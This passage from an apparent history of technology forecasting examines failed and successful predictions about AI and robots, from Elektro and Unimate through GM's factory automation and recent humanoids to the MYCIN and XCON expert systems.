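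The Japanese researchers turned the promise into a specification for parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. The computers would run programs written as statements in logic. By 1992 the researchers had built working machines, but none could hold a conversation, and industry had little use for the special hardware because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. In June 1992, after spending more than $400 million, the government offered the project's software free to anyone.

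The project met much of its engineering specification but missed the goals that had made it famous. Engineers can plan for a number of logical inferences per second, but nobody in 1981 knew how to write a comparable specification for understanding speech. As the work went on, the project narrowed to the goals it could measure. DARPA's vehicle had a similar problem with its speed and distance targets, though its yearly demonstrations showed delays early.

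### The silence after 1973

Disappointment also affects what people are willing to predict later. Brown quotes a discussion among people with Parkinson's disease, who had heard about one breakthrough after another. "You hear about it and then it's gone," one said. Another thought researchers should tell the public about a treatment only when it was 12 to 18 months from use.

AI researchers seem to have adopted a similar policy about human-level machines. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in Muehlhauser's collection came from two people, Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computer power to estimate when it might match the brain's. When a reporter asked John McCarthy in 1977, he said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and guessed that it would take five to 500 years.

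This could mean that researchers' confidence had come to better match what they knew. A range of five to 500 years is almost useless for planning, but it may have been an honest answer from someone who thought the missing ideas could come at any time. The 1972 survey of computer scientists supports this interpretation. The largest group expected adult human-level machines to take more than 50 years, and none existed in 2022.

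But a researcher who gives no date cannot be well calibrated, because there is nothing to check. Researchers also had good reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to evidence. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that the field was "being whipsawed by our history", and in that climate naming an early date risked ridicule, so it was much safer to name none. Muehlhauser knows of no further expert survey on the question until 2005, so for more than thirty years outsiders who wanted to know what the field thought had almost nothing to go on except the dates a few people were willing to publish.

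The change was smaller than it looks, however. The same collection has only five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists from before 1971, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications in the field contained nothing about how fast it would progress. Most researchers had always been silent on the subject. When the few famous optimists became quieter too after 1973, the most misleading forecasts disappeared from the public record, which still didn't include the views of most researchers.

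Researchers still made dated predictions in the 1980s. These were about road speeds and rules per second, and they appeared in contracts and project plans because funders asked for them. Researchers had good reason to stop giving near-term dates for human-level machines, but repeating the 1972 survey every few years would have been even better. It would have been cheap, and keeping the answers anonymous would have avoided embarrassing anyone.

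### How good is the theory?

Researchers in the sociology of expectations have mostly relied on case studies, usually of technologies that became famous for disappointing people, such as pig organ transplants and gene therapy. These cases are good evidence that the promise–requirement cycle happens, but they don't show how often it ends badly, because nobody has a comparable list of promises that funders accepted and researchers kept. The theory is also hard to refute because either outcome fits it. Researchers can attribute a failed promise to obligations that grew too heavy, and a fulfilled one to the effort it mobilized.

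The hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995, is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a regular pattern. On this curve, expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb gradually to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner publishes charts every year that place dozens of technologies along the curve.

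The curve fits poorly when people check it. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that had moved along the curve roughly as drawn, and more than 50 that had appeared for only one year. His review tests Gartner's placements, though, and Gartner can drop a technology simply to make room for newer ones. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), by Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, examines expectations more directly for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and finds that the patterns varied a lot. AI in the 1970s also fits the curve poorly, because Thomas Haigh found that the field kept growing during the supposed trough.

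Brown and Michael identified a deeper problem with models of this kind, which is that people treat high expectations as a sign that a technology is young and then explain them by its youth. Someone who says that AI is "at the peak" has usually assumed that expectations will fall, because a peak can only be identified afterwards. Gartner is not a neutral observer either. *The business of expectations* classes industry analysts as "promissory organizations", which increasingly organize the expectations of buyers and sellers.

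Defenders of bold promises reasonably argue that a promise can help bring about what it predicts. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies planned their products around it, partly because each expected its rivals to do the same, and the forecast held for decades. The effect can also work in reverse. Some of the later delay in machine translation may have resulted from the funding lost after the ALPAC report rather than from the difficulty of translation.

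It is hard to tell how much a promise contributed in any one case. DARPA funded vision research at Carnegie Mellon, which probably hastened ALVINN's development. But the Munich team, which was not part of DARPA's program, was driving faster by 1989. Any team that worked seriously on fast road-following in those years may have been able to achieve it, regardless of what DARPA had told Congress.

### Borrowing against future AI

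The sums that now depend on expectations about AI are far larger than DARPA's budget. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

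A bond is an unusually strict form of the promise–requirement cycle, because the borrower has to pay on fixed dates whatever the engineers have achieved. DARPA could drop a demonstration and leave its later budgets open. A company that has borrowed to build data centers has less freedom to back out and a strong reason to keep its public forecasts optimistic while the debt is outstanding. Its timetable for more capable models may be sincere but, like Kelly's schedule, is best checked against estimates from people who do not have to raise the money.

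Pessimism about a technology's effects can raise expectations of what it can do, as can optimism about profits. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asks why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption have done so well in the media. A warning that AI will soon take most jobs assumes very capable machines and can make investors expect them sooner.

Lenders need AI to be profitable, however, and that depends on deployment as much as capability. Models could improve as fast as anyone has forecast while competition pushes prices too low for borrowers to repay their loans. A financial crash would therefore be weak evidence that the capability forecasts were wrong when people made them. But a crash could make the forecasts wrong afterwards by slowing progress, because borrowed money pays for the computers used to train and run new models. A forecaster who expects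 rapid progress through 2030 is also assuming, often without saying so, that investors will keep funding it.

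## Robots on stage and robots in factories

Forecasts about robots are useful for separating errors about what machines could do from errors about how widely they would be used, because governments and trade associations count how many robots companies buy. But most people knew robots from fairs and television, where a machine only had to work for a few minutes in front of an audience.

### Elektro and Unimate

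Marsh's *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair* traces Westinghouse's show robots back to a remote control for electrical substations. Its inventor, Roy Wensley, knew that a box of wires would not appeal to the public. In 1928 he put it inside a human figure made of wallboard, named it Herbert Televox and had it unveil a portrait of George Washington. Reporters wrote that Herbert could manage an entire home, and Wensley worked hard to correct them.

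Elektro, the 1939 model, had 26 tricks and 48 relays, or electrically operated switches. An operator spoke into a microphone, and the syllables became electrical pulses that flashed a lamp at a photoelectric cell offstage. The relays then started the motors. Every command that began or ended a trick had three syllables, a pause, one syllable, another pause, and two more syllables. "Will you come / down / front please" started the robot moving forward, but other words with the same rhythm would have worked too. Operators kept to a fixed script, which suggests that each command just triggered the next action. The robot's replies came from phonograph records, and it "walked" on wheels along a track.

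Time explained before the fair opened that Elektro responded to the number and spacing of the syllables in a spoken command, not to the words. Anyone who watched it obey a sentence could still easily have concluded that it understood English. Time also described a failed rehearsal in Pittsburgh, from which reporters could learn more about the machine than from its 26 tricks. The designer, J. M. Barnett, ordered the robot to raise an arm, and it walked backward instead. Barnett grew excited, his phrasing got worse, and he had to cut the power.

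In an article that The Old Robots reproduces, Barnett estimated that a robot able to perform all 500 elementary human motions would need 1,026 relays weighing nearly half a ton. That is about two relays per motion, close to Elektro's ratio. The estimate treats human ability as a longer list of tricks and leaves out whatever would choose the next motion, which for Elektro was the operator.

By 1950 the press was presenting Elektro, alongside elevators and giant calculators, as a sign of what was coming. *Here come the Robots!* (Lobsenz and Lobsenz, 1950) reported that the mathematician Norbert Wiener expected "humanoid slaves" within 25 years. The date is the reporters' paraphrase, and the remarks they quote from him mention slaves but not a human shape. In a book published that year, Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labor, according to The American Interest.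 He may therefore have been thinking of automatic factories. If he meant humanoids, he was wrong, since nobody was producing them in 1975.

Unimate was a working machine, but simpler than it looked. In *The Origin of Robot Arm Programming Languages*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) explains that it recorded a sequence of positions and repeated them without making any decisions. From 1961 it handled red-hot door handles and other castings at a General Motors plant near Trenton, New Jersey, dropping them into pools of cooling liquid. It cost $25,000 and took about an hour to program, according to Assembly Magazine. In a history of the robot arm, Ernie Smith (2018) quotes a newsreel that described it as working "as skillfully as a man", whereas New Scientist covered it matter-of-factly.

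Buyers were scarce, and in 1966 Unimation's president, Joseph Engelberger, took the robot on The Tonight Show partly to boost sales, according to The Henry Ford's *Unimate Industrial Robot on "The Tonight Show with Johnny Carson," 1966*. George Munson (2010), the engineer who went with him, remembers two weeks of rehearsal. The robot was to putt a golf ball, pour a beer, conduct the band and pretend to play an accordion. Less than 30 seconds before the broadcast, a stagehand kicked the ball off its mark. The arm could not have found the ball by itself, but Munson noticed and Engelberger put it back with a flourish.

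Pouring the beer was harder. The robot's fingers were either open or closed and had no sense of touch, so they shook the can and sent beer into the air. The engineers adjusted the air pressure and then discovered that nearly freezing the beer solved the problem. The arm was versatile in the sense that engineers could teach it many routines, and viewers who saw it do several unrelated jobs could reasonably think it versatile. But it needed nearly frozen beer for this routine, whereas a person can also pour a warm one.

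### Why factories bought slowly

Factories had to prepare parts for Unimate, as the engineers had prepared the beer. A robot that replays recorded positions needs every part to arrive in the same place at the same angle, so the customer also has to buy fixtures (frames or clamps that hold parts in position) and feeders to deliver the parts. Die casting suited the robot because the casting machine always leaves the part in the same spot. Unimation eventually placed about 450 robots in that industry.

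Welding car bodies was a much bigger market, but the robots were less suited to it. The bodies hung from a conveyor that never stopped, and welding them took what Munson calls "a level of skill and intelligence the robot didn't have". The solution was an indexed conveyor, which moves each body forward a set distance and then holds it still so that the robot can repeat the same welds. General Motors rebuilt its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, along these lines in 1969 and reached 110 cars an hour, twice the rate of any other plant at the time. The new conveyor made the robots useful without making them more perceptive, but a manufacturer who wanted the same result had to rebuild a factory.

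Assembly was even harder. Brooks describes a 1973 Stanford program to assemble a water pump. To insert one pin, the arm had to feel around for the hole, count its attempts and check that it had not dropped the pin. This required measuring force, which the vast majority of industrial arms still could not do in 2021.

American manufacturers also had little reason to install robots, because labor was plentiful in the early 1960s and foreign competition was weak. A vice president at Ford told Unimation that he could use "thousands of them", but the engineer he assigned just passed the specification to other suppliers. Unimation did not make a profit until 1975, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*.

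Japanese companies were short of workers and took an interest in the Unimate despite its high price. According to Kawasaki Robotics, the first one built in Japan, in 1969, cost 12 million yen, or about 33 years of pay at a university graduate's starting salary of 30,000 yen a month. By 1982 about 50,000 robots were operating outside the Communist countries, 64 percent of them in Japan, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC). Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a robot. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982) reports estimates for Japan ranging from 3,000 to over 47,000. Still, American and Japanese companies had access to the same arm, so a difference in what robots could do cannot explain why the Americans were slower to buy.

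### The 1960s: housework, jobs and Asimov

Few popular forecasts of the 1960s took account of these obstacles. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* looked ahead to 2000. In it, experts at the Stanford Research Institute, where work on Shakey was just beginning, imagined mechanical arms that would fetch, cook and serve the week's meals. Household robots would also wash the dishes and windows, vacuum the rugs and cut the grass. By 2000, robot lawn mowers were on sale, though few people owned one, but nobody could buy a robot that cooked the week's meals. The cooking forecast was a capability error, since a machine that could cook in an ordinary kitchen would have found customers.

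The same essay contained the opposite mistake. Some of its futurists correctly judged shopping from home by video phone to be "entirely feasible", but were wrongly sure it would flop because women liked to get out of the house and handle the merchandise.

About 40 percent of the population was working in 1966, and the essay repeated an estimate that only 10 percent would be working in 2000. Nearly half of Americans had jobs that year. Such a forecast could come true only if machines were capable enough, employers bought them, and displaced workers found no other work. The last assumption was the weakest, and most people who worried about automation hardly discussed it.

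The committee that wrote to President Johnson in 1964 reasoned from two recent trends. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years, and unemployment had stayed high since the recession of 1958. The committee concluded that machines had displaced the workers, and assured Johnson that even faster productivity growth "can be expected from now on." Three years is a very short period to extrapolate from, especially just after a recession, when output usually recovers faster than hiring.

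The national commission that dissented in 1966 found that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked and had other causes besides technology. Its survey of industries also found much less automation than anecdotes suggested. John Diebold had complained for years about the lack of such facts, but some were easy to find. The United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, and Unimation was struggling to sell robots. The committee could therefore have avoided its mistake with evidence available at the time.

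The commission was right about the years that followed, partly because of the Vietnam War, but its confidence that governments could keep employment high through spending and taxes has held up less well. According to The American Interest, automation began to eliminate many industrial jobs after the recession of 1973–74.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made a more careful forecast about robots in 1964, in a New York Times article about his visit to that year's World's Fair. He was impressed by an IBM exhibit in which computers translated Russian into English, and wondered what machines might do in fifty years if they were already that smart. But he expected robots in 2014 to "neither be common nor very good". He was right about their quality. Whether they were common again depends on the definition of a robot. By then, factories around the world had about 1.5 million robots, and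 one manufacturer had sold more than ten million for the home, mostly vacuum cleaners. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) credits him with anticipating household robots that do a single job.

Asimov was less cautious about employment, expecting automation to take most jobs and leave people suffering from "the disease of boredom". He evidently thought other machines would do what robots could not, but he was no more accurate about this than Time was.

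### The automatic factory of 1985

Manufacturing experts made more specific forecasts in the 1970s. A Delphi study by the International Institution for Production Engineering Research reached good consensus on 94 future events. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces a summary from a paper presented in 1975. The median answers were that by 1980 software for automating and optimizing every step in making a part would be in wide use, by 1985 a central computer would run complete plants automatically, and by 1990 more than half of new machine tools would belong to systems that also moved parts between machines.

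The forecast for 1980 was wrong at least about adoption. In 1982 the Office of Technology Assessment still described the fully automated factory as something for the future, although its components were under development and in some use. The forecast for 1985 is harder to judge because its only claim was that such plants would be "a reality". The Japanese company Fanuc was already machining parts at night in a nearly empty plant in the early 1980s, so the forecast could be considered partly right on a generous reading, but it was badly wrong about ordinary manufacturing. Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, also criticizes the idea of a central computer, on which the experts had agreed, because small computers and dedicated controllers were already taking over factory control from mainframes in 1975.

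The same year, Engelberger wrote in the abstract of *Robotics, the Last Decade and the Next Decade* (1975) that by 1984 robots would have "shrugged off the demeaning adjective 'industrial'" if researchers took up the tasks he set out. This was partly a challenge to those researchers, and the condition makes it hard to score as a forecast. Robots had not shed the label by 1984. In 1982 they mainly welded, sprayed paint, and picked things up and put them down in a fixed spot, almost always in factories. Engelberger founded a new company in 1985 and eventually sold robots that carried supplies around hospitals. He was some years too early about the first such machines, and too early by much more about robots losing the "industrial" label.

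Participants at the 1981 workshop behind the Office of Technology Assessment's report disagreed about what would come next. Some computer scientists estimated that, with enough research money, they could market a flexible robot within the decade that would move freely around an unstructured place and do a wide variety of tasks on command. The report suggested that such abilities might be ten or twenty years away commercially and would take longer to spread. Even this more cautious estimate was too optimistic for such a robot. But the participants agreed that the biggest effects in the 1980s would come from automation in general, of which robots were only one part.

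Market forecasters were bolder. *Industrial Robots* (Breskin 1983), published in Esquire, counted just over 6,000 robots in the United States and expected 100,000 to 200,000 by 1990. Even the lower figure required sales of about 12,000 a year. The best year was 1985, with 6,748, and Tech Monitor reported a fall to 5,713 in 1986 and fears of another 30 percent drop. Had sales matched the 1985 figure every year from 1983 to 1990, the country would have had only about 60,000 robots. Japan installed more than that in 1990 alone, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, although Japan's broader definition of a robot accounts for some of the gap.

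In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics* reported two forecasts for GMF Robotics, which General Motors owned jointly with Fanuc. Laura Conigliaro, a Wall Street analyst, predicted that GMF would sell $155 million of robots that year and have 28.4 percent of the market, which implies a total market of $546 million. GMF's president hoped for sales of $500 million by 1990 with a share of at least 27 percent, which implies a market of up to $1.85 billion. *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* reports that imports in 1989 were $181.4 million, at least 62.7 percent of the market, so the whole market was worth at most $290 million.

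| Forecast for the United States | Made in | Forecast figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sales in 1985 | 1985 | $546 million | $483 million |
| Robot sales in 1990 | 1985 | Up to $1.85 billion | At most $290 million in 1989 |
| Robots installed by 1990 | 1983 | 100,000 to 200,000 | Below about 60,000 |

The one-year forecast was 13 percent too high, and the five-year goal was more than six times too high. Both were based on the same order books in the middle of a boom, but the five-year goal depended on one customer, General Motors, continuing to buy for much longer.

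Hunt and Hunt (1983) were more restrained, arguing in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* that robots were another stage in the long history of automation and that their effects would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

### General Motors

According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, General Motors announced a "factory of the future" with 4,000 robots in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1982. That was about two-thirds as many robots as the whole country had a few months later. In 1985 the company expected to have 10,000 installed or on order by the end of the year, and more than 20,000 installed by 1990. It had just announced Saturn, a new subsidiary meant to "leapfrog" the best Japanese small cars. At the end of 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported how much of this the company was cutting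 back.

| Plan | Position in late 1986 |
|---|---|
| Saturn: 500,000 small cars a year | 200,000 a year at the start, and larger, more expensive cars |
| Saturn: about 6,000 workers | Barely half as many at the start |
| GM10 family cars: computer-guided carriers take each body between independent work stations | Conventional assembly line |
| Automation makes plants more productive | Two of the newest, most automated plants less productive than many older plants belonging to American rivals |

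Each robot could usually do its own job, but getting hundreds of machines to work together was difficult. "The software has been a problem," said the chairman, Roger Smith. Some plants ran at half capacity because of faults in the computer systems. According to a student project hosted by the University of Texas, which drew on a 1991 article in The Economist, robots at the Hamtramck plant smashed cars and dismembered each other. Perhaps more importantly, according to the same project, the monitoring computers produced so much data that workers could not read it in time to correct the robots.

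General Motors had therefore misjudged what whole factories could do, an error that is easy to miss when looking at robots individually. A welding robot that works 99 percent of the time is impressive by itself. But if a line needs all 100 of its robots working in order to run, and each fails independently 1 percent of the time, the line runs only 37 percent of the time.

General Motors was also wrong about why Toyota was ahead. Its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, had fairly simple equipment but the best productivity and quality of any General Motors plant in the country. Toyota's advantage came largely from how it organized work, kept stocks low and caught defects. Robots also saved less labor than expected. Robert Lutz, a veteran of several carmakers, explained that they replaced assembly workers with technicians who cost more.

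Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of GM's strategy at $40 to 45 billion. It quotes the company's finance chief giving $45 billion as the company's spending on its automotive business since 1980, though people often repeat the figure as the price of the robots. A welding robot cost $70,000 to $120,000, so 10,000 of them would have cost at most $1.2 billion, less than 3 percent of the $45 billion. The rest went on new factories, tools, computers and car models.

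The case study's best-known comparison, cars made per employee, needs a similar correction. In 1986 General Motors made 11.7, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. But General Motors made over two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought most of its parts from other companies, so much of the gap exists because General Motors' employee count included more parts workers. Better evidence comes from Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA, who found that productivity in General Motors plants fell further behind Toyota's between 1984 and 1991, when the investment should have paid off.

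### Humanoids since 2024

Companies have recently returned to building humanoid robots and showing them at parties. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Bloomberg later reported that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, though the robots walked on their own. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it in every task she saw, including putting three things in a dishwasher, which took about five minutes.

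Remote control is not necessarily deceptive. 1X was open about using it, and recordings of the operators' movements can help train the robot to work alone. But a remotely controlled robot only demonstrates that its body can do a task, not that its software can. In an independent, Stanford-led competition in 2025, the winning program earned only 26 percent of the available credit on 50 simulated household tasks.

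Some humanoids have done paid work, mostly similar to what Unimation's robots did. Agility Robotics' Digit began moving plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse in 2024 and had moved more than 100,000 by late 2025. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the start-up Figure put sheet-metal parts into a fixture so that conventional robots could weld them. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. In spring 2025, BMW told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working there at a time.

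The market researcher Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Many went to laboratories, schools and shows, and it is unclear from the total how many were earning money. Factories installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Manufacturers' forecasts have been much larger. Figure's chief executive said in early 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over four years. In June 2024 Elon Musk expected more than 1,000 Optimus robots to be working at Tesla in 2025. In January 2026 he said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing much work in Tesla's factories.

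Musk's deployment forecast most likely failed because the robots were not yet good enough at the work. Reluctant customers cannot explain the failure, because Tesla owned the factories, had plenty of money and wanted the robots to succeed. Unimation, by contrast, had to persuade skeptical accountants at other companies.

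## Expert systems and the forecasts built on their early successes

Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s had better evidence of what machines could do than the people who watched Elektro or IBM's translating computer. In a blinded test, one expert system had chosen drugs at least as well as the faculty of a leading medical school. Another was saving a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year. Both successes were real, but they were poor predictors of how later expert systems would perform.

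### How the rules work

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 if–then rules, a number that grew to almost 500 by 1978. The program works backward from a goal, searching for rules that could settle it and then for the facts those rules need. It prompts the doctor for laboratory results and anything else that no rule can supply.

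Suppose a laboratory has grown a bacterium from a patient but has not yet identified it. Using Shortliffe's rules, part of the consultation would go roughly like this:

1. The top rule recommends drugs if some organism requires treatment, so the program tries to find out whether one does.
2. Another rule concludes that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
3. An organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so the program asks. The doctor types "blood", which is normally sterile, and the program concludes that the organism needs treatment.
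4. The program asks how the organism looks under the microscope and whether it grows in air. If it is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), a rule finds "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Certainty factors run from −1 to +1 and are not probabilities. When a second rule supports the same conclusion, it closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so factors of .8 and .5 combine to give .8 + .5 × (1 − .8) = .9.

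Further rules rank the drugs by the probability, based on Stanford's laboratory data, that each will work against a sample of the organism in a laboratory test. For the organism *Bacteroides*, for example, clindamycin gets .99 and tetracycline only .28.

A doctor could also ask why the program needed a fact and see the relevant rule in stilted English. This made the advice easier to check, but it could give the impression that the program understood medicine.

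MYCIN's response to a case outside its rules depends on what the doctor enters. If the doctor answers "unknown", the program skips any rule that needed the answer and applies the others. If the doctor names a bacterium that is not in its dictionary, the program reports an unrecognized response and repeats the question. John McCarthy pointed out that this would happen with the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished.

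McCarthy's other example is more worrying because the program gives no sign of trouble. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he describes telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. It recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before the course ended. Any doctor knows to treat the diarrhea as well. MYCIN had no concept of death, although it had rules about bacteria, tests and antibiotics.

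### MYCIN against the specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better one. A physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records and summarized each. The researchers ran the unmodified program on the summaries and gave the same summaries to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included in the comparison the treatment each patient had actually received.

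Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which were in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that a computer had written ten of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
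| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, much too small to show that it was better. The results are good evidence that the program was about as good as the specialists at this task. The specialists' average of 55.5 percent also shows how much experts disagreed about these cases.

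Because an outsider chose the cases and the judging was blind, this was a much stronger test than any demonstration in New York or Princeton. It was still narrow, because every patient had meningitis and so it did not test whether the program could recognize a different kind of illness. A physician had also decided which facts belonged in the summary. Yu and colleagues cautioned that the program's acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications remained open questions.

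Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The developers stopped active work on the program in late 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made much of its knowledge outdated.

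Some of these obstacles were avoidable. The same group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the working day of a cancer clinic. Entering data took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand. Stanford's clinic began using the program on a limited scale in May 1981.

Progress in the rest of medicine was slow. In 1970 the physician William Schwartz had predicted that by 2000 computers would act as a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reviewed that forecast at about the halfway point and found that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants. They still thought a range of very helpful programs was possible by 2000, but highly unlikely much sooner. Diagnostic programs were on sale by 2000, though few doctors consulted them regularly. Schwartz had roughly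 predicted what would be available but overestimated how much it would change medicine.

### XCON's savings and its upkeep

Rule-based programs did better in industry. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, and customers often ordered combinations that did not work. Technical editors had to check every order and write assembly instructions, which caused a bottleneck. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programming had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott of Yale) proposed a rule-based program. DEC was not convinced enough to pay for it, so he offered to build a prototype first.

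The result was R1, which DEC called XCON. It worked forward from the customer's order, adding parts and connections until the specification was complete. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and reached an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a teaching page from Middlesex University. At that rate, 80,000 orders would mean 1,600 to 4,000 mistakes. DEC could tolerate them because a technician can fix a badly configured computer. Schwartz and colleagues thought this tolerance for error was a large part of why such systems succeeded mainly outside medicine, since a missed fault in a telephone network does less harm than a misdiagnosis.

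The best-known estimate of XCON's savings is $40 million a year, which *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* repeats for 1986. The Middlesex page gives $25 million. DEC had several related programs by then, so the estimates may cover different ones. Both also depend on a guess about what the work would have cost without XCON. But even at $25 million a year, XCON was an excellent investment.

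XCON also became harder to maintain as it grew. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 6,200 about seven years later. Roughly half of them changed every year as DEC brought out new products, or about a dozen changes every working day. Adding a rule could alter the effect of others, so each change became harder to make safely. DEC eventually developed a new programming language, largely to make the rules easier to maintain, and began rewriting XCON in it.

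The limits of expert systems were foreseeable. In *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by Trappl and Vasko (1983), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden predicted that expert systems would "multiply enormously" over the next decade. She also warned that they could be improved rule by rule "only up to a point", after which the interactions between rules would become too difficult to control. Both predictions were good, but investors heard much more about the first.

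### From two programs to an industry

The most influential case for expansion was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was replacing land, labor and capital as the main source of national wealth, so programs that could reason with it would be enormously valuable. They also argued that Japan would take the lead unless the United States responded. Feigenbaum knew the technology as well as anyone, since his group at Stanford had developed MYCIN. He had also helped found two companies that sold it, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

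Customers of these companies usually saw a much smaller system than XCON. *AI memories*, the recollections of a banker who helped Teknowledge raise money, describes Teknowledge's standard demonstration as a wine advisor with about 40 rules. With so few rules, nobody has to worry about how they interact. A buyer could see that the method worked but could not tell what it would cost to keep 6,000 rules up to date.

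Investment in expert systems and the number being built grew anyway. Trappl (1986), in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that developers had probably built more than 1,000 expert systems and that American AI software companies had raised over $100 million in venture capital. By 1988, according to Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system. XCON was saving at least 250 times as much, so an investor who took it as typical would have greatly overestimated the value of the next system, even one that worked perfectly.

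Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size. That forecast was somewhat further off than the five-year sales goal of General Motors' robot venture, which was more than six times too high.

Even measurements of the existing market were weak. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now*, a newsletter article from about 1990, admitted to using a "less than scientific methodology". The newsletter's staff asked vendors about their sales, customers and what they believed people were using the products for. Vendors had a reason to exaggerate, and they might not have known when a customer stopped using a program.

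The decline was most visible in hardware. Many developers wrote expert systems in the programming language Lisp and bought expensive workstations designed to run it. General-purpose workstations and personal computers became fast enough to do the same work for much less money, and in 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, shrank for several years before going bankrupt in 1993.

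Lisp machine sales are therefore a poor measure of whether expert systems were useful, because a company could stop buying the machines and keep writing the programs. In Britain, most companies had never bought them. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British users for the government's Alvey program and found that American workstations had made little impact and that cheap software for personal computers dominated the market. The systems in operation were "relatively simple in form and scope". They thought this simplicity might help correct executives' misconceptions, but they also wanted companies to treat the simple systems as a step toward really significant applications, which risked repeating the first-step fallacy. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organizations, still found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

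### Why companies stopped using them

Gill's study is the best evidence of what happened to individual programs. From a 1987 catalog of commercial expert systems, he tracked down an important subset by telephone and collected details on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third were still thriving.

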